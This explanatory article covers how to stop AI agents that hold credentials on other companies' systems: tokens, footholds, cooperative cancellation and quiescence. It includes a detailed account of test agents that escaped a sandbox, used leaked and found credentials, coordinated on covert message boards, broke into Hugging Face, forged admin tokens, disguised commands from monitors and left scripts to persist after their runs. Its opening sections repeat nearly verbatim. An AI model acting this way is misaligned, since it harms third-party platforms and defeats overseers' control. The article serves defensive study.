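# Stopping an AI agent that holds access on other companies' systems

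## How an agent comes to hold access on systems its developer does not run

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output triggers actions on other computer systems. A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's text goes to a program that carries out the instructions in it, such as opening a mailbox, changing a file or renting a server. The supply of tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of them built to take actions.

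Many of the services an agent reaches through its tools belong neither to the company that made the model nor to the person using the agent. Each service lets the agent in because the agent's software presents a credential, and only the service determines whether that credential is still valid. Halting the model does not invalidate the credential, so stopping an agent takes work both at the company that runs the model and at every service where the agent has gained access.

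### The parts of an agent and who runs them

The model is a very large file of numbers, together with the servers that run it. On its own, it can only take in text and return text. An ordinary program called the harness sends the model the task and the record so far, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply calls for, and sends the result back to the model for another round. The tools might be a mail connector, a web browser or a command line. Many agents also have a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment for running the code the model writes.

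These parts can run on separate machines. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a service that first ran everything in one container and was later split up. Anthropic moved the harness out of the sandbox, and moved the log of everything the agent had done out of both. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Killing one harness process therefore does not end the agent's work if the log survives and something starts another harness.

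Three parties are involved. The developer is the company that trains the model and, where customers reach the model over a network, also runs it. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and gives it access. A platform is a third party whose service the agent uses, such as an email provider, a cloud company or a code host (a service that stores programs and their history). The developer and the deployer can each have a kill switch, a control that halts the model or the harness, and who holds which depends on the set-up. In the managed service, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, users define the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. With a coding agent on a laptop, the harness runs on the deployer's own machine and only the calls to the model go to the developer. Surapani and colleagues point out that the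 actor choosing an action, the user who asked for it, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate entities.

In this invented example, an office of twelve people sells booking software. Nadia, an employee, sets up an agent to read the support mailbox, fix small bugs in the software and push the corrected code to a code host. The harness runs on a computer in the office, and the model runs on the developer's servers. At Nadia's request, the agent has also written a nightly job, a short script that tests the latest code and publishes it to customers. The code host runs this script on its own machines at two every morning. The office is the deployer, and the mail service and the code host are the platforms.

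### What a credential is

A platform has no direct way to verify who is connecting, so it relies on a credential, a secret that proves a right of access. The most familiar credential is the password, which a person types. A program can instead use an API key, a long random string that it sends with each request to an API (the interface through which programs use a service). The key commonly stays valid until someone cancels it. A session cookie is a string that a website gives a browser after a successful login. The browser sends it back with every later request, and the site treats whoever sends it as the person who logged in.

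All of these strings work for anyone who has a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for web access tokens, calls a token with this property a bearer token and defines it as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder needs no further proof of identity. The token is sent as one line in a web request, the word "Bearer" followed by a string of characters, and that line is identical when the string is stolen.

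With a signing key, the secret never crosses the network. The holder signs a message with a private key, and the platform checks the signature against the matching public key. The private key is still usually a file, though, and a copy works as well as the original. An application can also use a signing key to obtain further credentials. Google, for example, offers "service accounts", which belong to an application rather than a person. The application signs a request with its private key, receives an access token in return, and repeats the process whenever the token expires. This requires no human involvement or user consent.

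Credentials also differ in how long they last. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, contrasts static credentials that persist throughout an agent's sessions with time-limited tokens that expire on their own.

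## How an agent comes to hold access on systems its developer does not run

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let the model's output set off actions on other computer systems. A program carries out the instructions in that output, such as opening a mailbox, changing a file or renting a server, whereas a chatbot's text goes to a person who decides what to do with it. The number of tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which were built to take actions.

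Many of the services an agent reaches through its tools belong neither to the company that made the model nor to the person using the agent. Each service lets the agent in because the agent's software presents a credential, and only the service determines whether that credential is still valid. Halting the model does not invalidate it. Stopping an agent therefore requires action both at the company that runs the model and at every service where the agent has gained access.

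### The parts of an agent and who runs them

The model is a very large file of numbers, together with the servers that run it. On its own, it can only take in text and return text. The harness is an ordinary program that sends the model the task and the record so far, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply calls for, and sends the result back to the model for another round. The tools might be a mail connector, a web browser or a command line. Many agents also have a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running code the model writes.

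These parts can be on different machines. Anthropic's engineering article *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that originally ran everything in one container. Anthropic later moved the harness out of the sandbox and kept the log of everything the agent had done separate from both. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. This makes the service more reliable, but it also means that killing one harness process does not end the work if the log survives and something starts another harness.

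The developer is the company that trains the model and also runs it when customers reach it over a network. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and gives it access. A platform is a third party whose service the agent uses, such as an email provider, a cloud company or a code host (a service that stores programs and their history). The developer and the deployer can each have a kill switch, a control that halts the model or the harness.

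Who can stop which part of the system depends on the set-up. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a managed service in which users define the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. With a coding agent on a laptop, the harness runs on the deployer's own machine, and only the calls to the model go to the developer. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for it, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate entities.

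In an invented example, Nadia works at a twelve-person company that sells booking software. She sets up an agent to read the support mailbox, fix small bugs in the software and push the corrected code to a code host. The harness runs on a computer in the company's office, and the model runs on the developer's servers. At Nadia's request, the agent has also written a nightly job, a short script that tests the latest code and publishes it to customers. The code host runs this script on its own machines at two every morning. The company is the deployer, and the mail service and the code host are the platforms.

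### What a credential is

A platform has no direct way to tell who is connecting, so it relies on a credential, a secret that proves a right of access. The most familiar is the password, which a person types. A program can use an API key, a long random string that it sends with each request. The key commonly stays valid until someone cancels it. (An API is the interface through which programs use a service.) A session cookie is a string that a website gives a browser after a successful login. The browser sends it back with each later request, and the site treats whoever sends it as the person who logged in.

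All of these strings work for anyone who has a copy, unless the platform adds a further check. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for web access tokens, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in the same way, without proving anything more. In practice, a web request carries the token in one line, the word "Bearer" followed by a string of characters, and a stolen string produces an identical line.

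The holder of a signing key uses a private key to sign messages, and the platform checks each signature against a matching public key. The private key never crosses the network, but it is usually stored in a file, and a copy of that file works as well as the original. An application can also use a signing key to get other credentials. Google, for example, offers "service accounts", which belong to an application rather than a person. The application can get a temporary token without any user's consent by signing a request with its private key, and it repeats the process whenever the token expires.

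An agent may handle several of these at once. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists API keys, access tokens, session tokens and one-time passwords sent by email. An agent that can read someone's mail can read those passwords too, so it may be able to complete logins on services that nobody connected it to.

### One delegation, step by step

Applications that needed someone's data once had to hold that person's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, sets out what was wrong with this. The application had to store the password, it gained far more access than it needed, and the owner could not shut out one application without changing the password and so shutting out all of them. The standard that Hardt edited, OAuth 2.0, replaces the shared password with a separate credential for each application. When Nadia connects the support mailbox, it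 works like this:

1. She clicks "connect mail" in the harness's settings, and her browser goes to the mail service's own login page. She types her password there, so the agent's software never receives it.
2. The mail service shows her which permissions the software wants, for instance reading messages but not sending them. These permissions are the scope of the grant. She agrees.
3. The mail service sends her browser back to the harness with a code. The harness exchanges the code for two tokens, an access token and a refresh token.
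4. The harness attaches the access token to every request for mail. The mail service checks it and returns the messages.
5. The access token expires, after an hour in the sample that Jones and Hardt print. The harness then presents the refresh token, which lasts longer and serves only to obtain new access tokens, and carries on.

Nadia takes part only in the first two steps. Access can then be renewed for as long as the refresh token remains valid. Hardt notes that the token checked in step four may be a reference that the platform looks up, or it may contain its own permissions and a signature. This choice affects how quickly anyone can revoke the token.

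Nadia connects the code host more crudely, by creating a personal access token in her account settings there and pasting it into a configuration file beside the harness. This is the usual route. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Coding agents often don't need a pasted token because they inherit whatever credentials are already on the programmer's machine, such as a signing key for remote logins or a saved cloud profile.

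An agent can use a credential without being able to read it. Anthropic keeps its customers' OAuth tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. When the model calls a tool, a separate proxy fetches the token and makes the request, so neither the model nor the harness handles the token. For code repositories, the service builds the token into the local copy at the start, so the agent can push without seeing it. In Anthropic's earlier design, code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, and anything that could read the container could steal them. To stop an agent whose token stayed in the vault, shutting down the proxy cuts off that route, but a token that the agent could read may have been copied anywhere.

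Nadia could also have let the agent drive a browser in which she had already logged in. The agent would then use her session cookie instead of a separate grant, so the mail service could cancel only Nadia's own session. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, South (2025) warns that agents working through a visual interface bypass every control that platforms have built around their APIs.

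### Four kinds of foothold

A foothold is anything on a platform that lets an agent act there, now or later. Examples include the mail grant, the code-host token, a logged-in session, an account the agent has opened, the nightly job, and a program left running on a rented server. For anyone planning a stop, the main difference between footholds is whether they can act without the model.

If the developer halts the model, Nadia's two tokens stay in their files and no mail is sent, but a restarted agent, a different agent or a thief could still use them. Idle credentials can stay valid for years. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, reports that 64% of the valid secrets it found from 2022 still worked in 2026.

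The office's nightly job is a script that needs no model, so it will publish the code at two in the morning whether or not the model is running. *Events that trigger workflows*, part of GitHub's manual, describes how such jobs work on the largest code host. A few lines in a file set the timetable, which can be as frequent as every five minutes, and GitHub's machines run the job. Removing a user from an organisation does not stop the scheduled jobs that run in that user's name, because they depend on whether the account itself is still active. If Nadia left and the office only took her off its member list, the job would keep running. GitHub automatically disables scheduled jobs after 60 days without activity, but only in public repositories.

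A model-calling job starts on a timetable or in response to an event, then calls a model to decide what to do. The timetable may be run by the model's developer or by another company. Anthropic runs both the timetable and the model for its "routines", which are saved instructions that run in its cloud as often as hourly, even with the user's laptop closed, and without requests for approval during the run. The user can pause or delete a routine, and an organisation's owners can switch routines off for every member. With GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became available to the public as a preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026), the code host runs the timetable. The model may come from GitHub's own Copilot service, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and GitHub requires a separate secret for each. If one developer refuses the call, the job still starts on schedule, and any step that needs no model may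 still run. Someone with access to the workflow file and another company's key could also switch the job to a different model.

The last kind is a self-hosted model, which runs on a rented or hijacked server and needs neither a developer's service nor anyone's permission. It does not have to be the same model that the original agent ran on. Anyone can download the weights of smaller models such as Qwen or Gemma, so an agent that began on a hosted model could in principle leave a different one running elsewhere. If the developer switched off the hosted model, the self-hosted one would keep running, and only whoever controls the server could shut it down.

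An agent can also turn one kind of foothold into another. A code-host token is an idle credential, but if its scope covers the files that define scheduled jobs, the agent can use it to push a scripted job that outlasts the token. Two modest restrictions help prevent this. By default, Anthropic's routines can push only to specially named side branches, and GitHub runs scheduled jobs only from the main branch, so a schedule added on a side branch has no effect until someone merges it. However, a job triggered by a push can run from a side branch without being merged.

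The office's parties hold different switches, and they also see different things:

| Party | What it sees | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text going into and out of the model, and the account that pays for it | The model, for this office or for everyone |
| Deployer (the office) | The harness's log, and the settings pages of its own accounts | The harness, both tokens, the nightly job |
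| Mail service | Requests for mail that carry the token Nadia approved | The grant, or the whole mail account |
| Code host | Pushes and nightly runs in Nadia's name | The token, the job, or her account |

None of the parties in the table has a complete list. The developer may have the conversation in which the agent wrote the nightly job, but it can't see the job run. The code host sees every run but has little reason to connect it with an agent. South observes that platforms often log an agent's requests in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own. The office is best placed to know everything, provided the agent has used only what Nadia gave it.

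### Grant, discovery and intrusion

Most footholds, like Nadia's, begin when somebody grants access. These grants tend to be broad. When a user creates a routine, Anthropic includes all of the user's connected services unless the user removes some, and the agent can both read from and write to them.

Agents also come across secrets that nobody meant to give them. GitGuardian detected about 29 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) distinguishes finding a secret from using it. Under its scoring rules, reading a file that happens to contain a colleague's credential does not count against an agent, but installing the credential where a later command will pick it up does.

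Some agents readily use credentials they find but were not given. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes trials in which researchers gave agents a restricted database identity and planted an administrator's password in a table. Agents came across the password in 106 trials and used it in 24. Eighteen of those 24 were on a single task, which called for a change to the database's structure that the restricted identity had no right to make. When the database refused, the agent searched the tables, found the password and made the change as administrator. Two small models account for all 24 cases, so the rate is weak evidence about larger ones. The trials still show that an agent can take administrator access when it is only trying to finish its assignment.

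Confusion about who owns a credential can have the same result. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), researchers left one user's valid token, unlabeled, in an agent's stored memory and then had the agent work for someone else. Each of the seven agents tested used the first user's token in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Without the stored memory, none did. The agents seldom checked whose account they had entered.

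The remaining route is intrusion, in which an agent gets past a protection without a credential that anyone issued or left exposed, as OpenAI's agents did at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The line between intrusion and discovery is not sharp. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reviews three cases involving Google's Gemini. In one, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Gemini guessed a password and entered a real protected service. In the other two, it found credentials in public repositories and used them on real systems. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases, though only after it had gained access. The public evidence does not establish malice in any of them.

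## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI realized it was involved on 20 July. By then, agents had also used footholds on two other companies' services, and some had spent the days after Hugging Face cut them off breaking further into OpenAI's systems.

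In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets software with a known weakness and must produce a working attack on it. The agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a secret string stored on the target. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without its usual safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It kept each agent in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Agents in separate sandboxes shared this store and used it to communicate with each other and to escape.

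Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards that the test version lacked.

### The warnings before July

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. In May, some that were stuck on tasks with missing files began leaving notes there for other agents. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform and set up a small relay program on its hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion, but its agents had left a program running on Hugging Face's machines more than six weeks before anyone there raised an alarm. An OpenAI team noticed some of the note-passing and forbidden internet access at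 around the same time.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created their own accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network. Responders traced the probing to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required." Stopping it then would have meant ending a test on OpenAI's own computers, whereas closing every foothold two weeks later would have required work at three other companies.

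The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down late on 4 July. Responders investigating on 5 July found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. OpenAI took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July, it was running a rebuilt version without the shared credential and with the abused routes blocked. It reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

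This clean-up quickly dealt with the flaw that the responders had found, but it did not change the models or the tasks that had led them to look for a way out. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt service, and by that afternoon they had a new message board in it.

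The research model kept what it had learned from having the first board after that board was erased. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the board was in use, and it found that training had rewarded agents for improvising such channels. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model think more readily of using Artifactory that way in July.

### Footholds on other companies' systems

Over the next five days, agents acquired these footholds outside OpenAI:

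- **A customer's workload on Modal**, a company that rents out computing power. The customer had left a security-testing application reachable from the internet. Agents broke into it on 9 July, took full control of its container and used it as a base for the rest of the campaign. They did not breach Modal's own platform.
- **A stranger's storage account** on a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Agents found the login in a public archive of pasted text on 9 July and were uploading files 45 minutes later. They kept credentials and attack files there.
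- **Leaked user tokens for Hugging Face.** On 10 July an agent found 14 of them in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the platform, and posted them on the message board for others to use.
- **41 Hugging Face workers**, the production machines that process uploaded datasets. Agents ran their own commands on these from 11 July.
- **A command channel**, the route by which instructions reach programs on other machines. Agents installed a script on the workers that fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place.

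Agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level control across several groups of Hugging Face machines in under 13 hours. Along the way they collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging. They then used the network credential to enrol the Modal workload, which belonged to a Modal customer, in Hugging Face's network. Neither Modal nor Hugging Face could see the agents' whole route from its own side.

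If OpenAI had halted every model on the evening of 11 July, the 14 tokens would have stayed valid. The script would have kept fetching its command file every five seconds, and anyone else with permission to change that dataset could have given it new commands. Copies of stolen secrets would have remained in the storage account, on the message board and in public Hugging Face repositories, where agents had placed some of them in encrypted form.

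### How the activity at Hugging Face ended

Something close to that experiment happened by accident. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They think an outside process probably killed these agents, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of budget, but they do not know what the process was. All eleven agents that their analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day.

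The intrusion continued without them. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents harvested credentials from Hugging Face machines in four cloud regions that afternoon, joined the company's private network at 22:59, and downloaded its source code at 00:50 on 13 July. But the pace dropped, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, 3,892 from 12 July and 1,130 from 13 July.

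Hugging Face ended the rest of the intrusion on 13 July by locking the remaining agents out of its systems and having Modal close the customer's workload to them. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs events up to 14:14 UTC that day. That time is weak evidence by itself of when the agents stopped, because Hugging Face rebuilt the record from their logs on a code sandbox. The record would have stopped when they lost the sandbox, whatever they were doing elsewhere.

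The transcripts that METR read are better evidence, because they show agents that were still running when they lost access. One saw that its token had expired, considered ways of making a new one, and decided to wait. Another thought the error message was due to maintenance or an overloaded server. A third posted on the message board that its Hugging Face token no longer worked. So the eviction, rather than the end of the test runs, stopped the activity at Hugging Face on 13 July, although most of the participants had already dropped out of the attack by then.

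MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an agent that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. That may be accurate for the earlier days of the campaign, but the three agents that METR quotes from the time of the lockout did not resist it.

### Two investigations, a week apart

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution and advised its users to replace their own tokens.

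The company did all this without knowing who was behind the attack. It wrote that it could not tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so it had no developer to contact. Commercial models were also little help with the investigation because their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead analysed the logs with an open-weight model on its own machines.

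After reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI had an alarm of its own about odd activity around Artifactory, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders searched files from the stranger's storage account, found Hugging Face credentials, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face answered that it had already rotated two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for help with revoking the keys.

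| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on production machines | The tests continue and nobody notices the intrusion |
| 13 July | The company cuts the agents off | Agents steal Artifactory's signing key, also unnoticed |
| 16 July | The company discloses the intrusion, operator unknown | |
| 17 July | | Staff ask, as customers, whether the intrusion affected their data |
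| 19 July | | An alert arrives at 12:03 UTC, and responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The company reports that it had already rotated two of the credentials | Responders make the link and block the test completely |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days before OpenAI began to stop them. Only OpenAI could halt the models, but for most of July it did not know it had a reason to. Hugging Face could protect only its own platform. It could not stop the agents, and the message board remained. METR notes that after 13 July a later set of agents found the board and adopted conventions that the first ones had left on it.

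### The leftover keys

A few hours before the last recorded action of the Hugging Face campaign, agents stole the signing key of OpenAI's Artifactory. Artifactory signs its access tokens with this key, which allowed the agents to forge an administrator's token on 13 July. They also left the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it and the code for forging tokens in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

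On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found these leftovers. They ran on a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which again gave agents control of Artifactory. OpenAI points out that they did not need a hidden program to keep their access, since they could create new administrator credentials at any time.

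Withdrawing the first model on 13 July would not have prevented this, because another model could read the same files. Replacing the signing key would have made the stolen copy useless, but OpenAI did not yet know that anyone had stolen it.

The alert on 19 July reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Over the next five and a half hours, agents took tokens from a software-building system and read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained control of the machine underneath Artifactory and, at 16:48, created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 but did not delete the new administrator account until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours later.

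### The clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods (small units of running software) that the models had created. The responders also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised, and started a full rebuild of the affected cluster, database and storage. It later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

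Those counts cover OpenAI's own systems, where it could search everything. Outside them, it needed other companies' help or consent. OpenAI had found the link to Hugging Face in files in the stranger's storage account, and it had to arrange for those files to be removed while preserving them as evidence. OpenAI's report gives the minute when agents shared the 14 leaked user tokens, but not when the tokens stopped working.

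Shutting down the models took longer than clearing the accounts. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It then found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family still handling a little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI was searching its own computers for its own models, with the whole company mobilised, and still missed a running copy for nine days after it understood what had happened. It is now building tools to halt tests by workload, type of agent or task.

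### What the agents were after

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass the ExploitGym test, and many had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI has never seen a model solve 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 make up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

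Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. They did not submit them because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents would have passed if they had submitted the flags they had calculated.

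None of this required an agent to avoid being switched off, and some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs so that others could learn from the result. But the group also produced much of what an agent trying to survive would need. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. Others left scripts meant to report to the board after their own runs ended, and a few of these worked. Two agents agreed to watch planted files and restore any that disappeared, so that the work would not be lost if either agent crashed. The agents did all this to get a better score, but the same methods would work equally well to keep a project going after the agents that started it were shut down.

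The record of what the agents did is also less reliable than a log usually is. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contain disguised commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Those METR found were small trials, aimed at a scorer the agents imagined, not at people. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt altered the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the tampering shows up in the transcripts. METR also had so much material that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do much of the reading.

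The case is a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would behave like this. These agents had their safeguards removed, ran on an unusually persistent model, and were given tasks with no honest solution. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the tendency to break into outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Removing the agents was probably easier in July than it could be in other intrusions. The agents wrote their plans on a shared board that OpenAI could later copy in full. When Hugging Face locked them out, the ones that METR quotes waited or reported the fault. OpenAI traced the stolen credentials because the agents had left them together in one storage account. An agent that meant to keep its access would have had good reason to scatter them.

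## What it means for an agent to be stopped

After Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out on 13 July, some of them were still running, and copies of the credentials they had stolen survived elsewhere. Whether the lockout counts as stopping them depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least five different claims:

1. Someone, or some program, accepted a request to stop.
2. The agent's process ended.
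3. A platform revoked the agent's credential.
4. The agent's authority can cause no further effect.
5. Someone undid the effects it had already caused.

An operator can often see within minutes that a stop request was accepted, the process is dead and the credential has been revoked, but can't safely conclude from these signs that nothing more will happen.

### The evidence for each claim

An acknowledgement shows that a request to stop was received, but it may not commit anyone to acting on it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* explains that a server can answer a tool call with a task, and the agent's software then checks back for the result. The software can also ask the server to cancel the task. According to the protocol's official documentation page *Class CancelTaskRequestParams*, the server decides whether and when to comply and "is only obligated to acknowledge the request". The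 task may never reach the status "cancelled".

The Model Context Protocol's Ruby library likewise never ends a tool's code by force, so a long-running tool has to keep checking whether someone has cancelled it. When a cancelled tool returns, the library withholds the reply, so the caller may not learn how far the work got.

Engineers use the term cooperative cancellation for a stop request that guarantees only an attempt to stop the job. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that a remote job may already have passed a point of no return when the request arrives, so no protocol could guarantee that it will stop. The paper finds the same design in A2A, a protocol that agents use to hand tasks to each other.

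A machine's list of running processes can show that a process has ended, but it covers only that machine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that is terminated while the sub-agents it launched keep running unnoticed, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) describes a program that starts a task as soon as it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so killing the agent triggers new activity. Lu's shutdown procedure, designed for test environments, disables such a task before stopping the agent. A separate verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.

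When a platform refuses a credential, the refusal shows only that the credential has been revoked. The agent may already have used it to obtain others, a server may still be relying on an earlier check, and requests the platform has already accepted may still be carried out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a purchase that times out. Revoking the agent's permission blocks a second attempt, but the first may have gone through, and only the seller's records can show whether it did.

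Showing that the agent can cause no further effects requires evidence from every platform its authority could reach. Someone has to deal with its past effects one at a time to show that they are gone. If Nadia's nightly job has published a faulty version of the booking software, the office can republish the old one, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as separate work that needs its own authorisation. Somebody in the office must still have access to the code host to restore the old version, so cutting off all access at once could hinder the repair.

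### The message already in the queue

Zhu and Wang use a short counterexample to show why the visible signs of a stop don't guarantee that there will be no further effects. In it, two independent sources of authority, A and B, support a remote worker, a program that collects jobs from a queue and carries them out.

1. Acting under A's authority, an agent places a message in a durable queue, one that keeps its contents when machines restart. It also makes a reservation with a provider, which a later step can turn into a real action.
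2. The operator asks for the agent's task to stop and receives a response that the cancellation succeeded.
3. The operator revokes the token the agent started with.
4. The operator sees the agent's process exit.
5. The remote worker collects the message and completes the reservation.

The operator was right that the task had been cancelled, the token revoked and the agent's process ended. But the message had already left the task, so the cancellation did not affect it. The queue had accepted the message before the token was revoked, and nothing checked the token again. The worker is a separate program on a different machine, so it did not stop when the agent's process exited.

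The same thing could happen at Nadia's office. She presses stop at six o'clock, and the harness confirms it. She revokes her personal access token at the code host and checks that the harness has exited. The nightly job, which never used her token, still runs at two in the morning and publishes the last code the agent pushed to customers.

To prevent this, someone has to disable the scheduled job at the code host. If Nadia thinks of this at three minutes past two, that night's run has already begun. Disabling the job may not stop it, so someone has to cancel the run separately. If the run has just handed the new version to another company's distribution service, the code host can correctly show that nothing is running while the version is still on its way to customers.

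The same gap exists in widely used server software. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, by pausing a request just after it passed its permission check. The test then deleted the permission, confirmed that Kubernetes refused a new request, and released the paused one. Kubernetes carried out the paused request in all 30 trials. The paper also tested NATS, a messaging system, by emptying a queue until the relevant counters reached zero. In all 30 trials, a message that NATS had already handed to an application still led to a new record.

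Kafka passes streams of records between programs. After it reported that it had deleted a permission, an old request still wrote its record in all ten trials, because one server had not yet caught up. Waiting for every server to catch up was not enough, because a request that had passed its check before the deletion still went through afterwards. The repair that worked also waits for earlier requests to finish, and in the test set-up it cut the rate at which Kafka handled records by 15 to 19%. Santos-Grueiro deliberately delayed the work at the worst possible moment, so these trials are good evidence that the gap exists, but they don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

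### Quiescence

Quiescence is the state in which a withdrawn authority can no longer cause any new effect anywhere. Programs may keep running as long as none of them can act on that authority.

Zhu and Wang define "stopped" exactly, in terms of a dated withdrawal of authority, a barrier at every provider, and an account of everything in transit. They call the source of an authority its root and give each root a version number. In the office example, the root is Nadia's grant to the agent. To withdraw version 1, the system writes a single permanent record that retires it and moves the root to version 2. After that, nobody can issue or extend permissions under version 1. The record also fixes the list of platforms the old authority could reach and the list of messages already in transit between them.

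Withdrawing the grant doesn't by itself stop actions already in progress, so each provider also has to install a barrier at the point where actions become final. A request that reaches the barrier under version 1 fails. Providers learn of the withdrawal at different times, and their clocks may disagree, so each provider orders events only in its own log. Suppose Nadia withdraws the grant at 18:00 and the code host's barrier goes up at 18:05. The code host has to reject a push at 18:06. A push that it accepted at 18:03 doesn't violate quiescence, but the code host has to issue a receipt for it so that somebody knows it happened.

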